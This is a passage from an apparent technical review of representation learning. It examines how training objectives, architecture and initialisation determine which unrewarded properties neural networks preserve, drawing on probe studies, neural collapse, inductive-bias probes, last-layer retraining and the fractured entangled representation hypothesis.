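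The probes already did well on untrained networks:

| Images | Layer of the untrained network | Property | Probe accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | Colour | 100% | 14.3% |
| Coloured shapes | ResNet-50, upper layers | Colour | 100% | 14.3% |
| Letters | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | Large and small letter | over 60% for each | 4.3% |
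| Letters | ResNet-50, before the final averaging step | Large and small letter | about 25% for each | 4.3% |

Among the coloured shapes, colour was the easiest property to read, followed by shape and then texture.

Compared with the untrained network, training made the rewarded property easier to read, unless its score was already at the maximum, and made the unrewarded properties harder to read, though their scores stayed above chance. This held for both architectures and both sets of images. So training a network on shape removed some of the colour information that its random weights had preserved.

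In AlexNet, the unrewarded properties were easiest to read in the last convolutional layer and became harder to read in each of the next two. The untrained AlexNet had the same downward pattern, so part of the decline comes from the architecture and isn't evidence that the objective acts most strongly near the output. The researchers had also narrowed those two layers to 29 units each for the coloured shapes, which leaves little room for information the task doesn't need. But narrow layers can't explain everything, because unrewarded properties also became harder to read in ResNet-50, which kept its full width.

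Hermann and Lampinen also compared networks by how similarly they arranged the same images. The correlation was 0.624 between two networks trained on shape, 0.408 between two trained on texture and 0.619 between two untrained networks. Networks trained on different properties resembled untrained networks more than they resembled each other. This shows how much narrow objectives can make networks differ, even when they have the same architecture and learn from the same images. It doesn't contradict the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns systems that have to do many tasks.

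### When two properties predict the same label

A new goal might depend on a property that was useful in training but never necessary. Hermann and Lampinen created this situation by making shape and colour redundant. For example, if every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange, either property alone gave the right answer. They then fitted probes to images in which shape and colour varied independently.

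Probes could read colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but they read shape considerably less accurately. Although shape predicted every label, its score in the last convolutional layer and the layer after it was lower than in the untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the labels, shape dominated, and texture fell below its untrained score in the last convolutional layer. The order was the same in ResNet-50. In each pair, the dominant property was the one that probes could read more easily before training.

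The loss can't explain this preference, because a network that uses only shape and a network that uses only colour get the same score. The preference depends on how easily the network can extract each property from its starting weights, so a property that would have been enough to solve the task can still be lost.

Training also often suppressed properties that partly predicted the label. In another set of networks, one property always determined the label and a second matched the label some of the time. After training, the second property was generally no easier to read from the network than before, and often harder. The amount of suppression barely changed as the match became more frequent, until the second property matched the label nine times in ten and its score rose slightly above the untrained level.

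A network can even rely on an easily computed property when a harder one predicts the label more reliably. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each string contained an easy property, which a single layer could compute. The second half contained a difficult one, which required a hidden layer because it depended on whether two particular digits were the same. The difficult property matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time.

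Probes could read the difficult property reliably only when the network was using it, and a probe with its own hidden layer and 2,048 examples did little better. But probes could recover a single digit from either half with around 80% accuracy, even when the property in that half did not predict the label. If the errors on two digits are independent, combining them correctly identifies "same or different" only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Partial suppression therefore harms a goal that depends on a combination of properties more than a goal that depends on one.

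### Neural collapse

Research on the last layer before the output seems to predict a more complete loss of information. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that when training continues after a classifier gets every training image right, the features of images with the same label bunch together until they almost coincide, which they called neural collapse. The average features of the categories also spread out evenly. With five categories, the cosine between any two averages, measured from their common centre, is −1/4.

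A common measure of the bunching is

NC₁ = (1/C) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where C is the number of categories, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within categories, Σ_B is the covariance of the category averages, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure approaches zero as the spread within categories becomes small compared with the spread between them.

However, NC₁ counts only the spread along directions that separate the category averages. In toy network C, whose features are shape and colour, the average is (1, 0) for circles and (−1, 0) for squares. Only the first number separates these averages, and all the variation within a shape is in the second, so NC₁ is zero. Yet a weighted sum of the two numbers still gives the colour perfectly. A low NC₁ alone therefore doesn't show that a network has lost the differences within a category.

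Several groups have proved that collapse should happen in a simplified model where training can freely adjust each image's features. The images never enter that model's loss, so only the labels can determine the result. A real network produces all its features with the same weights, so it can't change one photograph's features without affecting others. Photographs that look different also start out with different features. One group found collapse only on the training images, while another also found it on new images and even new categories.

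### Ten classes recovered from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) changed the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to separate the influence of the images from that of the labels. They merged the classes in pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using only the five merged labels.

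At the end of training, the last-layer features formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts. Yang's team also measured the average squared distance between the features of every pair of original classes, which includes the spread that NC₁ leaves out. The features of airplane images were close to those of dog images, but even closer to those of other airplane images. The two groups were still distinct after 1,000 passes through the training data.

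The researchers then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels. They projected the features of each merged class into two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together, and split the points into two groups. They trained a linear classifier on the original frozen features, using these groups as labels. After they matched the groups to class names, the classifier scored over 93% on test photographs, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

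The collapse had thus shrunk the difference between airplanes and dogs without removing it. The features resembled a version of network C in which the second number is a small multiple of colour. A network can therefore have high class separation, which Kornblith and colleagues linked to poor transfer, and still keep the merged classes apart. The recovery used the whole training set, so it doesn't show that a readout could learn the distinction from a handful of images. But once unlabelled images have revealed the two groups, a few labels are enough to tell which is which.

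The effect of the images appeared before the effect of the labels. During training, the features first formed ten clusters that matched the original classes, and later drew together into five. Yang's team saw a similar sequence when they randomly split each class in two, giving twenty labels. The features again formed ten clusters first. By the end of training, the network had separated the random halves, but the ten original classes were still detectable in the distances between features.

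### Labels that require two detectors

This result may depend on the unusual label "airplane or dog", so it doesn't show that networks keep distinctions whether or not the labels reward them. Airplanes and dogs share almost nothing that frogs, ships and horses lack, so the network probably needs one set of features to detect airplanes and another to detect dogs before it can give the same answer for both. The label therefore rewards computations that tell airplanes from dogs, even though the correct answer is the same for both. Recognising a circle, by contrast, doesn't require any computation involving colour.

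In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) varied this factor directly in small networks with one hidden layer. The inputs formed four clusters, two with one label and two with another. At one extreme, the clusters with the same label lay at opposite corners of a square, like red circles and blue squares in the toy example. No single direction separates the labels in that arrangement, so the network had to keep the clusters apart to get the answer right, and every hidden unit came to respond to differences between inputs with the same label.

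The researchers then moved the clusters so that a single direction could separate the labels. When the hidden units used a tanh activation function, the network discarded most of the differences among inputs with the same label, even if the separation was slight. With ReLU, strong traces of the original clusters remained however easy the labels were to separate.

To explain the difference, Alleman and colleagues examined how training changes the input weights w of one hidden unit:

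change in w ∝ Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is an input, εᵢ combines the network's error on that input with the unit's effect on the answer, and f′ is the slope of the unit's activation function. For a ReLU unit, the slope is 1 for inputs that activate the unit and 0 for the rest. A unit that happens to respond to red circles but not blue ones learns only from the red ones, so it becomes more specialised. For a tanh unit, the slope is close to 0 when the unit responds strongly, so further updates come mainly from inputs it responds to weakly. This evens out its responses to inputs with the same label.

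In the version with randomly placed clusters, probes for groupings that the labels ignored got better during training in ReLU networks and worse in tanh networks, though they did well in both. When the researchers capped the ReLU function at 1, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Saxe's team had found that measured compression also depends on the activation function, but their measurements reflected how researchers grouped activity into bins. A drop in a working probe's score is better evidence that a distinction has become harder to use.

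The need for separate detectors also doesn't guarantee that the last layer keeps the distinction. When Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with two other architectures, DenseNet behaved like ResNet, but VGG did not keep the merged classes apart in its last layer, even early in training. VGG still had to recognise both airplanes and dogs, so it presumably distinguished them in earlier layers and merged them before the last one. The researchers don't know why VGG differs. Their theorem proves that a simple network can keep clusters with the same label apart, but it covers only one hidden layer, a limited number of training steps, and clusters whose centres lie in unrelated directions, much like airplanes and dogs.

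### Natural groups of classes

Most real labels group things that resemble each other, so their shared features can justify giving them the same label. In CIFAR-100, for instance, the coarse class "large carnivore" contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves (*Grafit*, 2020).

Yang's team trained ResNet-18 on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100 and examined t-SNE plots of its features. In one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. In a group of invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed together, but the other three classes were more distinct. When the team used 20 random groups instead, the classes within each group were much better separated.

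This supports the objection about "airplane or dog", but it has another possible explanation. A random grouping usually puts bicycles and motorcycles under different labels, which trains the network to distinguish them. It also leaves each group with classes that look very different and are easy to separate anyway, whereas similar classes may be hard to separate even with a full set of labels. Comparing the same pairs in networks trained on the fine labels would help show whether the coarse labels caused the loss or whether networks learn these distinctions poorly even with fine labels.

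Studies on ImageNet suggest that the harm from merging natural classes depends on what the later task needs. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, replaced its 1,000 classes with 127 broader ones. The transferred network's average precision fell by only 2.8 points on PASCAL, a test of finding objects in photographs. For some other tasks, training on fewer classes even improved transfer. But PASCAL has only 20 everyday categories, such as dog and car, so it requires few distinctions within the merged classes. The result is therefore stronger evidence that broad categories are useful than that the network still learns fine distinctions.

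*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) describes a harder test, which merges ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 11 groups. One group contains 118 kinds of dog and another 59 kinds of bird. The score was the share of images whose nearest neighbour, judged by the network's features, belonged to the same original class. A network trained without category labels, only to tell each image from every other, scored 42.8%. A network trained only on the 11 groups scored lower.

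Training on both objectives together raised the score to 51.4%. The paper attributes the gain to the coarse labels, which help eliminate patterns unrelated to the classes. A network that has learned to discount the background of a photograph can more easily learn dog breeds. Suppressing such patterns can therefore make features more reusable, provided that the new goal doesn't depend on them.

### Lazy and rich training

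A network's features depend on its initial weights, especially their scale, as well as on the labels and the architecture. If the weights start out large, small relative changes across many of them can alter the output enough to fit the labels, so the hidden features stay close to their random starting point. If the weights start out small, they have to grow before the network can produce confident outputs, and they grow mainly in directions that help with the task. Researchers call the first case lazy training and the second rich training.

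A hidden layer with two units shows why the scale affects what survives. Let s be the shape and c the colour, each +1 or −1, and suppose that training has ended with these features:

h₁ = s/2 + k × c

h₂ = s/2 − k × c

The readout adds h₁ and h₂ and gets s, the right answer. The colour cancels, so the loss is zero for any k and does not push k towards zero. If the colour had not cancelled, training would have removed the part that reached the answer. A new readout can recover the colour by subtracting h₂ from h₁, which gives 2k × c.

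With large initial weights, k might be 3, and with small ones it might be 0.01. Suppose each feature also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When k is 3, the new readout almost always gets the colour right. When k is 0.01, even the best readout is right only about 56% of the time, just above the 50% expected by chance. A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink k further. In this small model, an unrewarded property can fade almost completely even though no term in the loss refers to it.

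Flesch (2022), in *Representation Learning for Continual Task Performance*, varied the scale of the initial weights in a network with one hidden layer from 0.01 to 3.0, keeping the images, labels and architecture the same. Each image contained a blurred spot, and a cue indicated whether the network should output the spot's horizontal or vertical position.

| | Lazy (scale 3.0) | Rich (scale 0.01) |
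|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | up to 10 times faster | slower |
| Tolerance of noise in the images | lower | higher |
| Components that explain 95% of the variation in the features | 9 | 6 |
| Components needed to keep top accuracy | 8 | 3 |
| The position that the cue makes irrelevant | still present | strongly reduced |

The lazy network's features preserved the layout of the images, with horizontal and vertical position forming a grid under either cue. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains that this is expected because a random expansion into many units approximately preserves which inputs are similar. The rich network compressed the grid under each cue until mainly the relevant position remained. Up to 60% of its hidden units responded under only one of the two cues. Removing the units for one task impaired performance on that task but not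 on the other.

This wasn't a pure change of labels, since each network learned both tasks and had both positions available somewhere in its features. But it complicates redirecting such a system, because a network can have features for a property and still suppress that property whenever its current task doesn't need it.

Flesch found a similar contrast in convolutional networks trained on pictures of trees, where the task depended on either the density of leaves or the density of branches. The lazy and rich networks both reached about 80% accuracy on new pictures. Every layer of the lazy networks kept both properties whatever the task. The early layers of the rich networks also kept both, but later layers increasingly represented only what the current task required. The objective and the accuracy were the same, so neither could explain the difference in how reusable the features were.

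People may also use something like the rich solution. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) combines a condensed version of this work with brain scans of people who had learned a similar task. The scans suggested that frontal and parietal regions represented the relevant information for the two tasks along separate directions.

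### How much survives, and where

Hermann and Lampinen found that unrewarded properties were harder to decode than in an untrained network, while Yang's team recovered unrewarded classes almost perfectly. Much of this gap probably comes from the kind of distinction each study tested. A network trained on the label "airplane or dog" had to compute the difference between airplanes and dogs on the way to its answer, whereas a network trained on shape never had to compute colour. The studies also used different methods, and a single linear probe can miss a small difference that becomes obvious after t-SNE spreads out the neighbours within each cluster.

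Together, the studies provide stronger evidence that suppression increases with depth than any one of them does alone. AlexNet's probe scores fall partly because of its architecture. But Alleman and colleagues found that in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, features in deeper layers matched the labels more closely and the inputs less closely. Flesch's rich networks changed in the same direction, and Kornblith's team found that the choice of loss mainly affected the last third of the network.

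Networks seldom seem to lose a distinction completely, but some come close. VGG merged the paired classes, nonlinear probes recovered little of the difficult property in the digit strings, and both simple and flexible probes scored low for content on the size-trained sequence models in *Refit the Probe*. These cases involve different architectures and tasks, so no single rule yet predicts which distinctions a network will lose.

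Most of these networks are small, and their labels name only one property or a few broad groups. When models train on very varied texts or captions, far fewer properties are unnecessary for the task, as colour is for the shape sorter. The models may still represent those unnecessary properties more weakly as training goes on, particularly if the properties are hard to extract or if an easier one usually gives the same answer.

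## Adaptation tests: what a model does with a few examples of a new task

A small set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. Suppose the shape sorter is taught a new task with two pictures, a red circle labelled "yes" and a blue square labelled "no". The rule could concern either shape or colour. If the network then answers "yes" to a blue circle, it has used shape. This preference is an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to adopt one kind of rule when its data fit several.

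Adaptation tests use this ambiguity to find which distinctions a trained model relies on by default. A linear probe trained on thousands of labelled examples may recover a property that the model would ignore when learning a new task from a hundred. Engineers who reuse a model often have little data for the new task, so the default matters in practice. Meng and colleagues froze the network in their few-example tests and measured the accuracy of new readouts. The main study in this area instead fine-tunes the whole model and looks for patterns in its answers.

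### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of the possible states of a situation, such as every arrangement of discs on an Othello board. Different histories can lead to the same state, just as players can reach some Othello boards by making the same moves in a different order.

The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and use the labels to make a small dataset. They fine-tune a copy of the model on it and record the copy's predictions for other inputs. Then they start again from the original model with new random labels. For the experiments below, they did this 100 times with 100 examples each. The probe measures which inputs tend to get the same prediction, not accuracy, because with random labels there is no right answer for a state missing from the examples.

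One score checks whether the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and the other whether it treats inputs in different states differently. With two equally likely labels, the scaled scores can be written as

same-state score = 2 × P(predictions agree, given the same state) − 1

different-state score = 2 × P(predictions differ, given different states)

A model that relied on the state and nothing else would score 1 on both. Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line, and four histories of its moves lead to two positions. Four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

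| | Right (position 2) | Stay, right (position 2) | Right, right (position 3) | Right, stay, right (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four copies has two pairs of histories that end in the same position. The predictions agree for six of these eight pairs, so the same-state score is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Of the sixteen pairs that end in different positions, eight get different predictions, so the different-state score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. These scores suggest that the copies distinguish the two positions but don't always give the same prediction for different histories that end in the same position.

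Neither score means much alone. A model that gives every input the same answer scores 1 for same states and 0 for different ones, and a model that guesses at random scores about 0 and 1. The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, so comparisons between models are fair only when the fine-tuning is the same. With 10 examples, one Othello model scored 0.862 for same states and 0.363 for different ones, and with 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853.

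### Orbits without a law of gravity

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of the planets' positions at regular intervals. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million weights was trained on these 20 billion tokens and learned to predict the next position.

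The model's predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen had an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, their squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next, so the researchers used these as the state. They fine-tuned copies of the transformer to predict simple functions of the state, using a version of the probe for numerical answers. For comparison, they fitted a simple predictor, called the oracle, directly to the true states. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

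The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. They scaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet had length one. The model then had to work out only the sun's direction and relative distance, but its predicted forces were still poor.

In a larger test, the model learned to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. The researchers then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the model's predictions. The true law is

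F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search never found it. For one sample of 1,000 predictions it returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and for another F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). All five samples gave different formulas. When the researchers applied the same search to predictions from the oracle, it recovered the true law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the transformer lacks the right law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model, and if the predictions follow no simple formula, a formula search will probably return something different each time.

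The comparison with the oracle is also slightly unfair, because the oracle received the masses directly. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so its mass is hard to infer from the positions. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled moments from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance changed within an orbit. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Its predictions gave F ∝ m₁ / exp(r), which is still wrong, so the missing mass information is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

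### Kepler's description and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the way the model received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated at first as bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the model had to learn which ones were close together. Using the trained model that Vafa's team had released, Liu and colleagues found that a linear readout of these lists recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A model with an inaccurate map can't calculate distances well, and the force depends on distance. (The map could also exist in a form that a linear readout misses, as Liu's team acknowledges.)

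They instead trained new transformers on exact coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the models learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions the models could use.

With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the size and orientation of each orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the probe recovered the force at about 0.999 and the properties of the ellipse at about 0.9. Liu and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and Newton, who explained them by a force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. A longer history lets the model fit an ellipse and continue it.

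These models were all trained to predict the next position, so the objective alone didn't determine which description became easiest to read. The models with longer histories also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Someone who chose a model by its loss would therefore get one whose features are less convenient for calculating forces.

This doesn't overturn the result from Vafa's team, since Liu and colleagues used probes and didn't test how their models adapt to a new task from a few examples. Every sun in their simulation also had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. Kutluozen and colleagues showed that a linear probe can read such a smooth property even from random features. The contrast between short and long histories is therefore more informative than the score of 0.999.

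### Grouping positions by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a setting they call the lattice, both of which have a finite number of states. In the lattice, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions and can't step off either end. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. One was a transformer, which can use all the earlier moves at every step. The other four process the moves one at a time and keep a running summary. At least 99% of the trained networks' top-ranked moves were legal.

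The table gives the scores before and after this training, with five positions for the lattice.

| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
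| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

Training on the lattice made every network better at recognising that two histories led to the same position. In Othello, training lowered the different-state scores of all five networks, meaning they more often gave different boards the same answer. Some of that fall is harmless, because a network that guesses at random gets a high different-state score. But the transformer's same-state score did not improve. Earlier work had shown that simple readouts can recover the board from Othello-GPT, so a network can represent the board in a readable form without using it to learn something new.

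Vafa's team suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves. On the five-position line, an agent at position 2, 3 or 4 can move either way or stay, while at either end it has one fewer legal move. Moves in the training sequences were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the best possible prediction depends only on which moves are legal. Telling position 2 from position 3 therefore doesn't improve a network's next prediction.

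To test this, the researchers calculated the different-state score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the transformer, the scores were 0.626 and 0.710 on the lattice, and 0.458 and 0.625 in Othello. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both settings. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, they often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

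These results favour the view that the loss shapes the features, because the networks relied on the distinction that their loss rewarded. But the gap in scores could also arise because states with the same legal moves tend to be similar in other ways. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs of positions with different legal moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network that represented the line perfectly but gave nearby positions similar answers would also show a gap. The reconstructed boards are harder to explain this way.

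The transformer did worst on the lattice, perhaps because of how it uses memory. A network that reads one move at a time has to store the agent's position, or it can't detect when the agent reaches an end. Similarly, the regulator in Wentworth's theorem has to store what it will need later. A transformer can recompute the legal moves from the full history at each step, so it has less need to keep the exact position in its features.

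### Does a good probe score predict reuse?

Vafa's team also trained the Othello networks on three new tasks that depend on the board: which player has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. For all five kinds of network, those already trained to predict moves beat untrained ones on every task. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on counting discs, from 85.5% to 96.5% on comparing halves, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on edges. None of these tasks requires predicting legal moves, so training on a narrow objective produced something useful for other goals, even in networks that did poorly on the probe.

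The researchers combined the two probe scores into one number by dividing the same-state score by one minus the different-state score. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance on the new tasks, and conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better. However, they don't give the signs of the correlations. Correlations calculated from the published scores for all ten networks, trained and untrained, match the reported sizes almost exactly, but those with accuracy are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks.

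Much of this comes from the untrained RNN. Its different-state score in Othello was 0.990, which makes the divisor 0.010 and the ratio 22.8. That is by far the highest ratio of the ten, although the network's accuracy was the lowest or nearly the lowest on every task. Among the five trained networks, the correlation is still negative, about −0.6. The ratio is probably a bad summary, since it is high for networks whose answers are close to random. The separate scores may still reveal real failures, but these correlations give no reason to think the probe can predict how well a network will transfer.

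### Retraining only the readout

Another group of experiments suggests that a small amount of data can achieve more. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that rely on misleading clues. Their main example, Waterbirds, requires a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The dataset's creators pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. A network trained on these pictures does well on typical ones and badly on waterbirds over land.

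Kirichenko and colleagues froze the trained network and replaced its final layer with a new one, fitted on a small held-out set. In that set every combination of bird and background was equally common, so the background no longer helped. They did the same for three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading clue is the person's sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and the clue is the presence of words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the clue is whether a comment mentions a group such as Muslims or women.

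The worst-group accuracy below is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and clue the classifier finds hardest.

| Dataset | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

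The average falls because it weights the groups by how common they were in training, and the misleading clue helps with common cases. On the worst groups, the new readout did about as well as the best methods that retrain the whole network.

This works only if the frozen features already contain the property that matters, in a form that a weighted sum can separate from the clue. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds well but gave more weight to the background.

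The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because they started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. So the researchers also trained networks from random weights on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise, and the bottom half showed something harder. When the top half always predicted the label, the networks used only the top half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new readout could still recover the bottom half if it showed other digits or clothing, but not reliably if it showed cars and trucks. When the top half was misleading in just 1% of the training pictures, a readout could recover the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

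The failure with cars and trucks fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks can suppress a hard property when an easy one predicts the same label. The success at 99% suggests that a few exceptions in training are often enough to prevent this. Each exception adds to the loss of a network that relies only on the easy property.

These experiments test a fairly small change of goal. The labels always named the bird, so the original objective rewarded recognising birds, at least whenever the background was misleading. The new readout recovered the goal the researchers had intended from the beginning. A new goal, such as telling young birds from adults, would be a harder test.

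Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer had a limited effect on a larger preference. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture, while people mostly use shape. On pictures where texture and shape conflict, a standard network chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, but a whole network trained on those pictures chose the shape 81.4% of the time. The last layer can only reweight the features it receives, and here the shape features were apparently too weak or too mixed with texture.

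The results look very different from those of Vafa's team, partly because the balanced set makes the background useless to the new readout, whereas the inductive bias probe doesn't rule out the groupings the model already tends to use. A network can therefore keep a distinction without using it until new data rule out the easier alternatives.

### Features that mix two properties

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the same method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the training set had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the cancerous ones did. A network could therefore learn that a patch means "harmless". To make a balanced set, the researchers pasted patches onto some pictures of cancerous lesions.

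| Type of picture | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Harmless, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Cancerous, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Cancerous, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The retrained readout found many more of the cancers, but it also gave many more false alarms on harmless lesions without patches, and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. It was more accurate on pictures with patches than on those without, for both kinds of lesion. If it had learned to ignore patches, they should have made little difference. It may have learned to tell the pasted patches from the real ones.

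Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of a picture activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion, and the new readout could keep these while dropping others that responded only to patches or the edges of the picture. But it also kept some features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight on such a feature can't remove the information about the patch without also removing the information about the lesion. A readout could in principle cancel the patch by combining several mixed features, but it would need enough data to learn how. The evidence for mixing comes from heat maps of a few examples, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

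Later work has found that the last layer isn't always the best one to retrain. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others in which the best layers to retrain depended on how the new data differed from the old.

### Identical outputs from differently organised networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare two networks that behave identically and argue that one would be much easier to reuse. They suggest, in their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured when a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one way of adding pencils and another of adding ducks. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other,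 so that changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees in the background.

The evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. The network receives the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour of that point. Running it on every point produces the whole picture. Researchers can draw the activity of any unit inside the network in the same way, to see how the picture develops from layer to layer.

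One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while a program randomly changed the networks that produced them. The skull emerged without anyone setting out to make one. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks produced practically identical pictures.

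The networks were very different internally. The bred network represented the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and used it throughout, and it had separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's units showed irregular patches, and symmetry was absent for 12 layers, appearing only at the output. Gradually changing some single weights in the bred network opened the mouth or made the skull wink. Changing weights in the trained network distorted the picture without producing meaningful changes.

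The difference remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of units and changed weights in random directions. This is evidence against the possibility that the trained network has the same features in a different format, just as Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours". The difference also remained with ReLU units.

They think the order of learning explains much of it. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder were symmetric long before they looked like faces, so later changes built on the symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture. In an earlier study, Woolley and Stanley used the same breeding program to evolve networks directly toward Picbreeder pictures and got more bloated networks. That suggests the fixed target matters more than gradient descent.

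If the hypothesis is right, a test of whether a network contains some information can miss how hard that information is to reuse. Someone who wants a skull with bigger eyes could change one mechanism in the bred network, but would have to change several in the trained one without disturbing the rest. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adopts the hypothesis and similarly argues that two networks can match on all the observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them.

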